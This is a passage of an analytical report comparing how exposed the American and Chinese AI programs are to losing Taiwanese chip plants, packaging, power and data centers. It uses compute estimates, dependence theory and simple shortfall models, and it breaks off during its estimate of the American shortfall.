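# Unequal Dependence of the American and Chinese AI Programs on Chip Plants, Power and Data Centers

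## The two AI programs and what each is built on

The United States and China run the two largest artificial-intelligence programs in the world. A country's AI program is everything it uses to develop and run frontier AI: the firms, private or public, their staff, their chips and the electricity the chips consume. Much of this is physical, and war, sabotage or disaster can destroy it. Which country would lose more of its AI capability if one whole class of physical asset were gone, such as Taiwan's chip factories, China's chip factories, the electricity supply or the data centers?

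The American program has several times the computing power of the Chinese one, so it has more to lose, but it would also have more left after a loss of any given size. Nearly all of the American program's chips pass through Taiwan, while China makes part of its own. Yet *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, which researches the AI industry, puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times the American level. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, so it covers the wider economy and is not a direct measure of AI's exposure.

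Strategists now seriously discuss such strikes, notably under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM is the claim that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance and that this threat deters such bids. Wartime attacks already hit data centers in the Gulf in 2026.

### From design to data center

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models, and it starts as a set of design files. Nvidia, the American firm whose graphics processors (GPUs) lead the market, designs its accelerators and has other companies make them. Google does the same with its TPUs. In China, Huawei designs a line called Ascend.

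The files go to a fab, or chip factory, which usually belongs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is Nvidia's foundry, and SMIC in China is Huawei's. Lithography machines at the fab print the circuits in layers onto a disc of silicon, which the foundry then cuts into separate dies. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, points out that a single company builds the machines for the finest circuits. Huawei is limited to 5–7 nanometer-class processes, according to Epoch AI. The nanometer figure labels a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.

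A processor die needs fast memory beside it. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* defines high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, set next to the processor to feed it data. According to Akimitsu, three firms supply essentially all of it. Advanced packaging joins dies and memory into a finished accelerator, and TSMC does close to ninety percent of this work. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Taiwan therefore dominates two successive stages of the supply chain.

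Every accelerator needs processor dies, memory and packaging, and whichever is scarcest limits how many chips can be finished. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) therefore tracks the three separately. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing and says new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. There is little spare capacity at present, so if a plant were lost today, no comparable idle plant could take over its orders.

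Akimitsu measures concentration at each stage with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000. Packaging scores 8,100, which a firm with 90 percent of the market would produce by itself (90 × 90), and HBM scores 4,174. The cloud business, in which companies rent out the computers in their data centers, scores 1,410, about what seven equal firms would produce. The index ignores geography, so the cloud's low score doesn't show that data centers are spread out. Packaging is concentrated both in few firms and in few places, which makes it a chokepoint, a supplier or place that handles most of an input and that nobody can replace quickly. Akimitsu also argues that the harm comes when such an input is unavailable, while a higher price does little harm because the input is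 a small part of the final product's cost.

Assemblers next mount the accelerators in servers. Much of this work has moved closer to American buyers. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* puts Mexico's share of American server imports at nearly 40% in the second quarter of 2026. The move reduces dependence on Taiwan less than the trade figures suggest, because the Mexican plants assemble servers for Taiwanese manufacturers and their accelerators have usually been through Taiwan already.

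The servers are installed in a data center, a building that supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. A data center draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, with the rest going to other server parts, cooling and electrical losses.

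All four classes of asset are stages of this chain, and losing them would do different kinds of damage. Fabs and packaging plants, in Taiwan or in China, produce the computing capacity that a country adds each year. Data centers hold the capacity already installed, and the grid keeps it running. Losing a fab would reduce future additions but leave installed chips working. Destroying a data center would also destroy the chips inside it, while a blackout would stop them without damaging them.

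### Counting in H100-equivalents

Accelerators differ so much in power that a plain count of chips means little. Researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the H100, an Nvidia accelerator. The conversion uses each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ those of the H100)

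The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch uses the 16-bit speed for chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic.

The formula has no term for memory, an omission that matters most when a model is in use. A model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory for each step. Much of the chip's arithmetic power may sit idle during the fetch. Training keeps the arithmetic units busier, which is why Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training.

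The H20 shows how large the error can be. Nvidia designed this chip for China after American export rules tightened in October 2023, limiting its arithmetic speed to satisfy the rules but giving it unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which the formula converts to only 224,000 H100e. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise China's total by almost 1.3 million H100e.

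Correcting for memory probably raises the American total by more than the Chinese one. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent with a context of 262,000 tokens already in memory. The index accounts for the size and speed of the memory and the speed of the links between chips. The Russian trade-press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that one GB300, from Nvidia's recent Blackwell family, is worth eight H200s on this index, although its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is far smaller. By mid-2026 Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity on the index but only half of its peak arithmetic. Export rules bar the sale of these chips to China. Chinese firms smuggle and rent some of them, but most serve American companies.

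The index has its own weakness, since it leaves out software. When Epoch checked it against Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. H100e remains the common unit and is good enough for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

### The size of the two programs

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e of computing capacity, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total covers chips that Chinese firms have bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented abroad. A companion article estimated how much capacity China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after they had finished. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk considers its supply estimate reliable only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because rented and smuggled chips leave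 few records.

Two rough checks are possible on the part of the total that excludes rented chips abroad, about 1.8 million H100e. First, Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100e through 2025, or roughly a third of all Chinese computing capacity, which implies a total near 2 million. Second, a reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese official speech that gave the country's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 as 1,590,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). This works out at 1.6 million H100e if the officials counted 16-bit operations, but only 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast. The checks are loose, and the type of operation in the second is unstated, but neither suggests that ChinaTalk has missed an enormous reserve.

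Epoch AI estimates that chips totaling about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. China's 2.8 million would be about 14% of that. Because delivery and installation take time, Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter and estimates that 16 million were in operation.

These totals go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*), and the accumulated stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). At that pace, the 20 million at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 32 million by mid-2026. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e (Epoch AI, *AI chips*), over two-thirds of what ChinaTalk attributes to all of China.

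The American share of AI chips depends on how one counts them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts chips by the company that owns them. Epoch's import data, which come from customs records and figures on Chinese production, sort them by the country where they end up. ChinaTalk's total measures access to chips, regardless of who owns them or where they are.

| What is counted | United States | China | Source |
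|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five largest owners only) | just over 5% (without smuggled or rented chips) | Epoch AI and Epoch AI |
| Chips by destination, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Chips within reach of the country's firms, spring 2026 | no comparable estimate | about 14% of the end-2025 world total | ChinaTalk |

The five owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together they held about 14 million H100e, and Google's 5 million alone exceeded the top of ChinaTalk's range for China. The true American share by ownership is higher than 71%, because that figure leaves out companies such as xAI and CoreWeave.

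The United States has widened its lead as a destination for new computing power. It received 60 to 63% of the total each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reported in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. Over the whole period, China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, so its average chip had little more than half the arithmetic speed of the world average. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in a dataset of 500 large systems and China had 15%. The study's method differs too much from the customs data to conclude from the two Chinese figures that China's share fell.

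Chips are not always in the same country as the company that owns or uses them. American cloud companies build data centers abroad, and Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use to train and run their models from cloud companies. Who suffers first from a blackout or an attack on data centers depends on where the chips are, so the destination figures are the better guide to those risks. They are a poor guide to the effects of a loss of chip production, which would hurt whoever was waiting for the next delivery, including a Chinese firm that planned to rent the chips in Malaysia.

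## What it means for one side to depend more than the other

A country depends on a supply if going without it would harm the country. *Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), a standard work on international relations first published in 1977, contrasts a country that imports all its oil with one that imports furs, jewelry and perfume of the same value. Only the oil importer would be in serious trouble if the shipments stopped.

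The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that unequal dependence gives one country power over another. In Akimitsu's summary, a large state steers trade toward smaller partners and then exploits the dependence this creates. Suppose two countries each sell the other $10 billion of goods a year, and one has an economy of $10 trillion and the other of $100 billion. If the trade stops, both lose the same amount of sales, but that amount equals 0.1% of the large economy and 10% of the small one. Whether one side loses more therefore depends on whether the loss is measured in dollars or as a share of the economy.

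*Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026) compares Hirschman's one-sided picture with the American-Chinese trade war of 2025. On September 29, Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed firms, and on October 9 Beijing replied with its broadest export controls so far. Within weeks both governments suspended their measures, but neither repealed them. If only the United States had had leverage, it would have escalated and China would have given way. China also had leverage because it has 90% of the world's processing capacity for rare earths. One year of bargaining is thin evidence for a general theory, but it shows that a country can be the dependent side for one input and the stronger side for another. The two AI programs therefore need comparing one class of asset at a time.

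### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Keohane and Nye distinguish two kinds of dependence. Sensitivity is how much a country loses, and how fast, while its policies stay the same. Vulnerability is how much it still loses after it changes them. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil seem equally sensitive to a price rise. If only one of them can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

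The country that loses more at first may lose less in the end. In one of Keohane and Nye's examples, a shock hurts country A more than country B, but a change of policy soon removes nearly all of A's losses while B's persist. A high import share is therefore only a sign that sensitivity may be high. The United States imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore of aluminum, but Keohane and Nye would not call this vulnerability without knowing what substitutes would require "in time as well as money". Likewise, the share of American chips that come from Taiwan does not by itself establish vulnerability.

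In the oil and bauxite cases, a buyer depends on sellers. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that the shape of the whole trading network also matters. Networks tend to grow hubs because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, and because firms at the center learn from all the business they handle. Once a hub exists, it is hard for any user to leave alone. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their detailed evidence comes from bank messaging and the internet, and they mention supply chains only as a likely further case. Still, the mechanism fits a foundry well, since each big order brings experience that helps it win the next one.

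A government that denies a rival access to a hub can keep using the hub itself, whereas an earthquake or a missile that destroys it closes it to everybody. American law claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, and Natalucci and Rebucci point out that every modern chip needs American design software or tools at some stage. Washington can therefore keep Taiwanese chips from Chinese buyers while American firms continue to receive them. If the Taiwanese plants were destroyed, this authority would be of little use, and American firms would lose the most deliveries.

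### How economies under attack adapt

Many strategists have expected a modern economy to collapse once it loses an essential input. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, finds that this belief was already widespread before 1914, when influential writers thought complex supply chains made industrial countries fragile. The two world wars mostly proved them wrong. In the early 1960s the American economist Mancur Olson attributed this to substitution.

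His best-known case, recounted in a commentary on the economic policy site VoxEU, is the bombing of the German ball-bearing industry. Allied analysts considered ball bearings essential to German arms production, and factories around the town of Schweinfurt had about half of the country's capacity to make them. American bombers largely destroyed these factories between August and October 1943, but this had almost no effect on German war production. Much of the machinery could run on plain bearings instead, which left enough ball bearings for the uses that needed them. The Germans also moved labor and capital into new bearing plants spread across safer places.

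Olson concluded that the planners had used the wrong kind of model. An input-output model with fixed proportions assumes that each engine always requires the same number of bearings. It therefore predicts that a factory without bearings can make no engines, but only because the model allows no alternative. This objection may also apply to Epoch AI's estimate of the two countries' exposure to semiconductor shocks, which uses input-output tables. If the calculation keeps the recorded proportions fixed, it estimates sensitivity and is a poor guide to vulnerability.

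Olson concluded from Britain's food supply in the Second World War that no good is essential in itself, though some of its uses are. Before the war, Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour, fats, butter, cheese and sugar. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half the rate of the war's first nine months, yet the calories eaten per person hardly changed, because farmers grew more and people ate more bread and potatoes. Several countries that were nearly self-sufficient in food at the start of the war fared worse, because they were poorer and had fewer luxuries to give up, or because their markets were too poorly connected to move food to where people needed it.

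He also acknowledged that substitution works best in a rich economy that has lost only part of its supply. Germany lacked natural oil and made synthetic oil as a substitute. After it lost Romania's oilfields in August 1944, synthetic oil was the only source left, and bombing pushed output permanently below consumption. By December, German plans for the Ardennes offensive relied on capturing Allied fuel. The economic historian Harrison reports a similar result in the Pacific, where American investigators judged that the naval blockade alone would have halved Japan's war production by August 1945. Harrison and fellow economic historian Voth conclude that Germany did eventually crack, but only after far more time and effort than the Allies had expected.

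Akimitsu argues that some steps in making AI accelerators, such as advanced packaging, have no substitute. A 2016 study by Barrot and Sauvagnat, which Akimitsu cites, found that natural disasters at suppliers caused large losses for their customers, mainly where the input was specific and hard to replace. This suggests that accelerators, while they are being made, are more like oil, which is hard to replace, than like ball bearings, which can be swapped for plain bearings. The closest substitute for an accelerator is an older, slower chip that uses more electricity for the same work.

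Once the chips are running, though, computing power is more like food. The same data center can train a frontier model, answer scientists' questions or generate novelty pictures, and its owner can drop the least important work first. A program that loses 40% of its capacity may therefore lose much less than 40% of the value it gets from computing. By Olson's reasoning, the program with more inessential uses can better withstand a loss, and that is more likely to be the larger program.

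### Four measures of loss

Computing capacity is easier to count than its value, so the comparison has to start there. It can use any of four measures.

Absolute loss is the number of H100-equivalents a program lacks because of the damage, and it is usually larger for the bigger program. Share lost is that shortfall as a percentage of what the program would otherwise have had, and it better indicates how much the damage disrupts the program's own plans. The ratio between the rivals is the larger program's capacity divided by the smaller one's, and it matters most if the two are racing. Delay is the extra time a program needs to reach a fixed goal, such as having enough chips to train a model of a certain size.

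Share and ratio are closely connected:

new ratio = old ratio × (1 − share lost by the larger program) ÷ (1 − share lost by the smaller program)

The ratio therefore always moves against the side that loses the bigger share. It also shows how far apart the two programs still are, which the shares alone do not. A program can lose a much bigger share than its rival and still be several times as large.

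### Cutting the flow

Call the capacity that a program has installed its stock, K, and the capacity that new chips add each year its flow, F. If nothing goes wrong, the program will have K + Ft after t years. Now suppose that it loses a share d of its deliveries and manages to replace a share s of what it lost, for example by ordering from other plants. It then lacks d(1 − s)F for every year that the cut lasts, and its shortfall, as a share of what it would have had, is:

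shortfall after t years = d(1 − s)Ft ÷ (K + Ft)

The formula holds until supply returns. It assumes that the flow would otherwise have been constant and that no chips wear out.

The formula gives a program's sensitivity when s is zero and its vulnerability when s is at the highest value the program can achieve. For the real American program, d depends mainly on Taiwan. For the Chinese program, it depends on whether China loses the chips it buys, smuggles or rents from abroad or the ones SMIC makes at home.

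This example uses invented figures to show how the measures behave. Side A has a stock of 16 units and adds 16 a year, but suddenly loses the plants that supply 90% of its deliveries. Side B has a stock of 2 units and adds 0.8 a year, but loses half its deliveries. Neither side replaces any of the lost deliveries. The table shows each side's position after one year.

| Invented example, after one year | Side A | Side B |
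|---|---|---|
| Capacity without the cut | 32 | 2.8 |
| Capacity with the cut | 17.6 | 2.4 |
| Absolute loss | 14.4 | 0.4 |
| Share lost | 45% | 14% |
| Delay, if full supply then returns | about 11 months | 6 months |

A loses more than B in units, in share and in time. Without the cut, A would now have 11.4 times B's capacity. It has 7.3 times, which is still far ahead but slightly below the 8 times it had at the start of the year, so the cut has reduced A's lead by a little more than it would have grown during the year.

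The importance of A's smaller lead depends on what extra capacity can achieve. If each doubling of capacity improves a program's AI by about the same amount, the drop in A's lead from 3.5 doublings to 2.9 is modest. The same loss could be decisive if a goal requires a minimum capacity. If that minimum is 20 units, A would have reached it after three months but now misses it for the whole year. If it is only 10, A had reached it before the cut.

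Each delay in the table equals d(1 − s) times the length of the interruption, provided that deliveries resume at their old rate and the program did not reach its goal in the meantime. The delay does not depend on the size of the stock or the flow. Program A, for example, lost 90% of a year's deliveries and is 0.9 years late.

Finding other suppliers can reverse the result. If A replaces 80% of its lost deliveries and B replaces none, A ends the year 9% short and B ends it 14% short. Their shortfalls are equal when A replaces about 68%. A is always the more sensitive side in this example, but if it replaces more than that, it is less vulnerable than B, like the first country in Keohane and Nye's comparison.

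A's greater reliance on the lost plants explains only part of the gap between 45% and 14%. If B also lost 90% of its deliveries, it would be 26% short after a year, still far less than A. The rest of the gap comes from A's faster growth. A was about to double its capacity within the year, so half of the capacity it expected to have at the end didn't exist yet. B was growing by only 40%, so most of its expected capacity was already installed.

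Real growth has been faster than A's. The world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so about 62% of the total capacity was less than a year old and would have been missing if all deliveries had stopped a year earlier.

As the cut continues, the shortfall approaches d(1 − s), which is 90% for A and 50% for B. After five years A would be 75% short and B 33%, but A would still have six times B's capacity, because the tenth of its deliveries that still arrives is larger than everything B receives. B can catch up only if its remaining deliveries exceed A's. Even if A received nothing, B would need 35 years at its reduced rate to reach A's 16 units, but if B's remaining deliveries doubled every year, it would take just over five years. Over a long interruption, the smaller side's ability to expand its own production may matter more than the size of the first loss.

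A short interruption has very little effect. The formula measures time from when deliveries stop, which is later than the day a plant stops, because finished chips are still on their way to customers. Harrison similarly argues that attacking an enemy's resources in war achieves nothing if the fighting will end before those resources could have become weapons.

### Destroying the stock

If a program loses data centers holding a share r of its chip stock and deliveries continue, its shortfall after t years is rK ÷ (K + Ft). This shortfall, by contrast, is greatest on the first day and then falls, as new chips make the lost ones a smaller part of the total.

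Suppose that A and B from the example each lose a quarter of their stock, while their suppliers are untouched. A's lead is still 8 to 1 immediately after the loss. A year later, A has 12.5% less capacity than it would have had without the loss, and B has 18% less. A's lead is then 12.2 to 1, compared with 11.4 to 1 if neither had lost anything. A lost 4 units, eight times as much as B, but that equals only three months of A's deliveries, while B's half unit equals seven and a half months of its own. Fast growth therefore helps A recover from a loss of stock, even though it makes A more exposed to a cut in deliveries.

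An attacker may be able to destroy only a certain amount of capacity, whoever owns it. Losing half a unit would reduce A's stock by 3% and B's by 25%, so A's larger stock also protects it.

A can recover quickly only if the factories are working and it has somewhere to put the chips. If A lost a quarter of its stock and 90% of its deliveries together, replacing the 4 lost units would take two and a half years of the remaining deliveries. New buildings and power connections may also take longer than the chips, in which case the formula underestimates the recovery time.

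The harm from a blackout depends on how long it lasts. Keohane and Nye treat a country's total sensitivity as the area under a curve of its costs over time, and we can use the same method to compare a blackout with a lost factory. In a month without any power, A would lose the use of its 16 units for a twelfth of a year, or about 1.3 unit-years of computing. From the cut in deliveries, A loses 7.2 unit-years in the first year, three-quarters of them in the second six months.

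## American dependence on chips made in Taiwan

The often-cited figure that Taiwan makes 92% of the world's leading-edge logic chips (the most advanced processors, as opposed to memory) is old. Akimitsu lists it among market shares for 2025 but takes it from a 2021 study. That study predates TSMC's volume production at 3 nanometers, which began in late 2022, and at 2 nanometers, which began in the last quarter of 2025. In 2021, TSMC's first Arizona plant was also still years from opening.

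The meaning of "leading-edge" has also changed. In 2021 it usually meant processes below 10 nanometers. TSMC now counts 7 nanometers and below as "advanced", and these processes brought in 77% of its wafer revenue, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Both definitions include many phone and computer chips. The American AI program depends more narrowly on the processor dies for accelerators, which mostly use 4- and 3-nanometer processes.

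TSMC makes nearly all of these dies. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," a market analyst told the news agency AFP, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). The remark is a rough generalization, not a measurement, but Samsung and Intel have yet to win a large share of the business.

TSMC now makes some of its dies in Arizona, and a 2022 plan allows a rough estimate of the share. Taiwan News' *Taiwan's TSMC ups Arizona investment to US$40 billion* (2022) reports that the company expected its first two Arizona fabs to produce more than 600,000 wafers a year, worth $10 billion. Only the first is running. If it accounts for half of that plan, its $5 billion a year is about 5% of TSMC's annualized revenue from 5-nanometer and finer processes in the second quarter of 2026, and about 9% of the revenue from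 the 5-nanometer family alone, which includes the Arizona fab's 4-nanometer process. Taiwan's share of the relevant wafers would then be 91 to 95%, or a little less if prices have risen since 2022, so the old figure of 92% is still about right, though partly by luck.

### Packaging

Taiwan's hold on packaging is at least as strong. TSMC had about 90% of CoWoS, the type of advanced packaging that most accelerators need, in 2025, according to an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that Akimitsu cites. All of TSMC's CoWoS plants are in Taiwan. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 describes the one under construction in Arizona as the company's first advanced packaging plant abroad (*台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*). Some of the remaining 10% is probably Taiwanese too, since rival packagers such as SPIL are also from Taiwan.

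CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which describes the order of the work. Machines first place processor dies and high-bandwidth memory side by side on a wafer with very fine wiring. They then cut the wafer up and mount each piece on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the server. Without the first step, a die has no fast link to its memory and is useless as an accelerator.

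A wafer made in Arizona may therefore still need to be packaged in Taiwan. Apple and Nvidia already buy chips from the Arizona fab, but many of these chips must cross the Pacific for packaging, according to an April 2026 Reuters report relayed by 聯合新聞網 in *台積電高層：擬2029年前在亞利桑那州啟用晶片封裝廠*. If packaging in Taiwan stopped, most of Arizona's accelerator dies would pile up unfinished. The two shares should not be averaged, because the American program would lose whatever the worse-hit stage couldn't deliver, currently 90% or more of its new accelerators.

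AI servers also depend on TSMC for parts other than accelerators. None of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory is Taiwanese, but *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists the base die, the bottom layer of a memory stack, among the uses of TSMC's 3-nanometer process. The servers also need ordinary processors (CPUs), and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says almost all CPU designers are TSMC customers.

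Chip packaging has no spare capacity to make up for a loss. Wei told investors in July that capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". A Taiwanese trade report, translated in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), estimates that TSMC will be able to package 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and that it plans to reach 260,000 by 2028.

### What Arizona adds, and when

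TSMC has pledged $265 billion for its American plants, including $100 billion pledged in July 2026. The fab dates below come from EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The packaging dates come from the two articles by 聯合新聞網.

| Plant in Arizona | What it is for | State and schedule |
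|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | In high-volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | Tools due in September 2027 |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm family | Site preparation in July 2026 |
| Fifth phase | Further expansion | Groundbreaking scheduled for December 4, 2026 |
| Amkor's plant | Packaging | Completion due by mid-2027, production in early 2028 |
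| TSMC's packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Due to open by 2029 |

The second fab's date has moved forward slightly. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), TSMC was already installing the fab's tools by October 2026, which leaves less than a year until volume production. If the third fab takes about as long, it will start production in the middle or second half of 2028. That would be at the early end of the 2028–2030 range in Tom's Hardware's April 2025 article *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*.

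Amkor, an American packaging company, should begin the first substantial packaging of chips in the United States in 2028, a year before TSMC's own packaging plant is ready. Its new lines will then take time to reach full output. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reports that the two companies signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026, under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor in the United States.

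Arizona will also lag in technology, getting 3-nanometer production almost five years after Taiwan did. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, says in The Business Times' *TSMC eyes smaller tech gap between US and Taiwan chipmaking fabs* that new processes start in Taiwan and that moving one abroad takes at least a year, even when the company hurries. A Taiwanese law passed in 2025 also forbids TSMC to export its most advanced process. The law should allow 2-nanometer production in Arizona by late 2028, when a newer generation is due to start in Taiwan. The lag probably matters less for AI than for phones, since designers of large accelerators often stay one generation behind the newest process.

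The $265 billion is a weaker guide to future supply than the table. In July, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule for turning the latest $100 billion into plants, and that the pace would depend on the market and customers. He expected the money to pay for at least four plants, counting both fabs and packaging plants. TechSpot (2026) calculates that the campus could eventually have ten fabs and two packaging plants.

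TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. According to 张, it plans 13 new leading-edge and packaging plants there over the next several years and five or six abroad, some of them outside the United States. If all the plants were the same size, about 70% of the new capacity would be in Taiwan. That is well below Taiwan's present share, so American dependence should fall, but slowly. Wei has also sent a team to assess sites in Texas and is discussing a partnership with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, but neither project has a date.

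Demand can outgrow such plans, as an official forecast from 2022 shows. When TSMC announced the second fab, a White House economic adviser said the two plants "could meet the entire US demand for advanced chips", as AFP reported in The Sun Daily's *Biden hails giant semiconductor project in Arizona*. TSMC expected the plants to bring in $10 billion a year in revenue. The company is now on course for total revenue of about $176 billion in 2026, three-quarters of it from North American customers. At that level, the two plants would cover less than 8% of what those customers buy.

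### Samsung and Intel

Outside China, Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives to TSMC, but their capacity is small by comparison. If Taiwan had 92% of leading-edge logic in 2021, producers elsewhere shared the other 8%. Companies other than TSMC share about 10% of advanced packaging today. Samsung and Intel also use some of their capacity for their own chips, such as Samsung's phone chips and Intel's processors.

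The 8% may understate what the fabs could do in an emergency. Accelerators take up only part of the world's leading-edge wafers, so a government that put AI first could switch phone and computer chip lines to accelerators, if the fabs had designs they could manufacture. Even a few percent of all leading-edge wafers would then be a larger percentage of accelerator dies.

Engineers design a chip for one foundry's process, because the dimensions, the electrical behavior of the transistors and the library of ready-made circuit blocks differ between foundries. To move a design to another foundry, they must lay out the circuits again, check them, make test chips and correct the faults before volume production can start. Wei estimates that choosing a foundry and ramping up production there takes about five years.

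Wei has an interest in making it sound difficult to leave TSMC, and his five-year estimate includes time to prepare new capacity. A company that moved an existing design into a fab that was already running would skip that stage, but it would still be unlikely to finish within months, because TSMC takes at least a year to move a process it already knows into another of its own plants. A range of one to five years seems reasonable, which means Samsung and Intel would replace very few dies in the first year.

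Packaging could move out of Taiwan sooner than chip fabrication. Intel's EMIB technology connects dies through small pieces of silicon set into the substrate, and it can use dies from other companies' fabs. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has welcomed it because TSMC can sell more wafers if Intel packages some of the accelerators. For the United States, this may be the most valuable substitute in the next two years, since Arizona already makes dies but has nowhere to package them. Products designed for CoWoS, TSMC's own packaging technology, would need some rework, and Intel would have to expand while customers are already looking for extra capacity.

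### Blockade, damage and occupation

How long supply stops depends on what happens to Taiwan.

A blockade could stop chip exports without damaging the plants. It could also halt production by cutting off fuel, since Taiwan generates much of its electricity from imported natural gas. In April 2026, when conflict in the Middle East was disrupting gas shipments, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough gas "through at least May". That was about six weeks ahead, and the supply presumably included gas not yet shipped, which a blockade could turn away. TSMC keeps safety stocks of chemicals and gases but did not say how large they are.

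Deliveries would resume perhaps three to six months after a blockade ended. A wafer spends months in a fab, and a fab that has shut down must retest its machines before it can rely on them.

Physical damage could take years to repair. Work on the third Arizona fab began in April 2025, and its tools are due almost two and a half years later, with production after that. Construction is faster in Taiwan, where a 3-nanometer fab that TSMC added to its plans in October 2026 should reach volume production in the first half of 2028. A reasonable guess is that replacing one destroyed plant would take two to four years. If many plants were lost together, their owners would all be waiting for lithography machines from a single supplier, and Taiwan's experienced engineers might be dead, displaced or abroad.

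A Chinese occupation of Taiwan could end American supply even if the plants were undamaged. The plants might not run for China either, because they need foreign machines, parts, chemicals and software, but that would not restore American deliveries. Supply would return only through a political settlement or new capacity elsewhere. TSMC says that developing a new process, building capacity for it and reaching high volume takes more than five years. Copying a process that already runs in Arizona would be quicker if enough of the staff and suppliers were available.

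These durations are inferences from construction schedules and a single statement about gas, and no war has tested them. They suggest that one year is a reasonable model of a long blockade, while two years would cover only the start of an occupation or of the recovery from heavy damage.

### The American shortfall

The shortfall formula uses a stock, a yearly flow and the share of deliveries lost. The American stock in mid-2026 works out to about 23 million H100e, which is 72% (the American share of chips by destination) of the estimated world total of 32 million.

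The flow of chips is harder to estimate. The low estimate assumes that the United States would have kept receiving chips at the same rate as in the year to mid-2026, about 14 million H100e a year (62% of the stock). The high estimate assumes that the stock would have grown 2.6-fold again in the first year, which would have required 37 million H100e, and that deliveries would have been the same in the second year.

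In the low case, Taiwan accounts for 90% of deliveries, and other suppliers replace 10% of the loss during the first year and 20% over two years. In the high case, all deliveries stop and other suppliers replace none of them. The replacement rates are assumptions based on how slowly chip designs and packaging can move to other suppliers.

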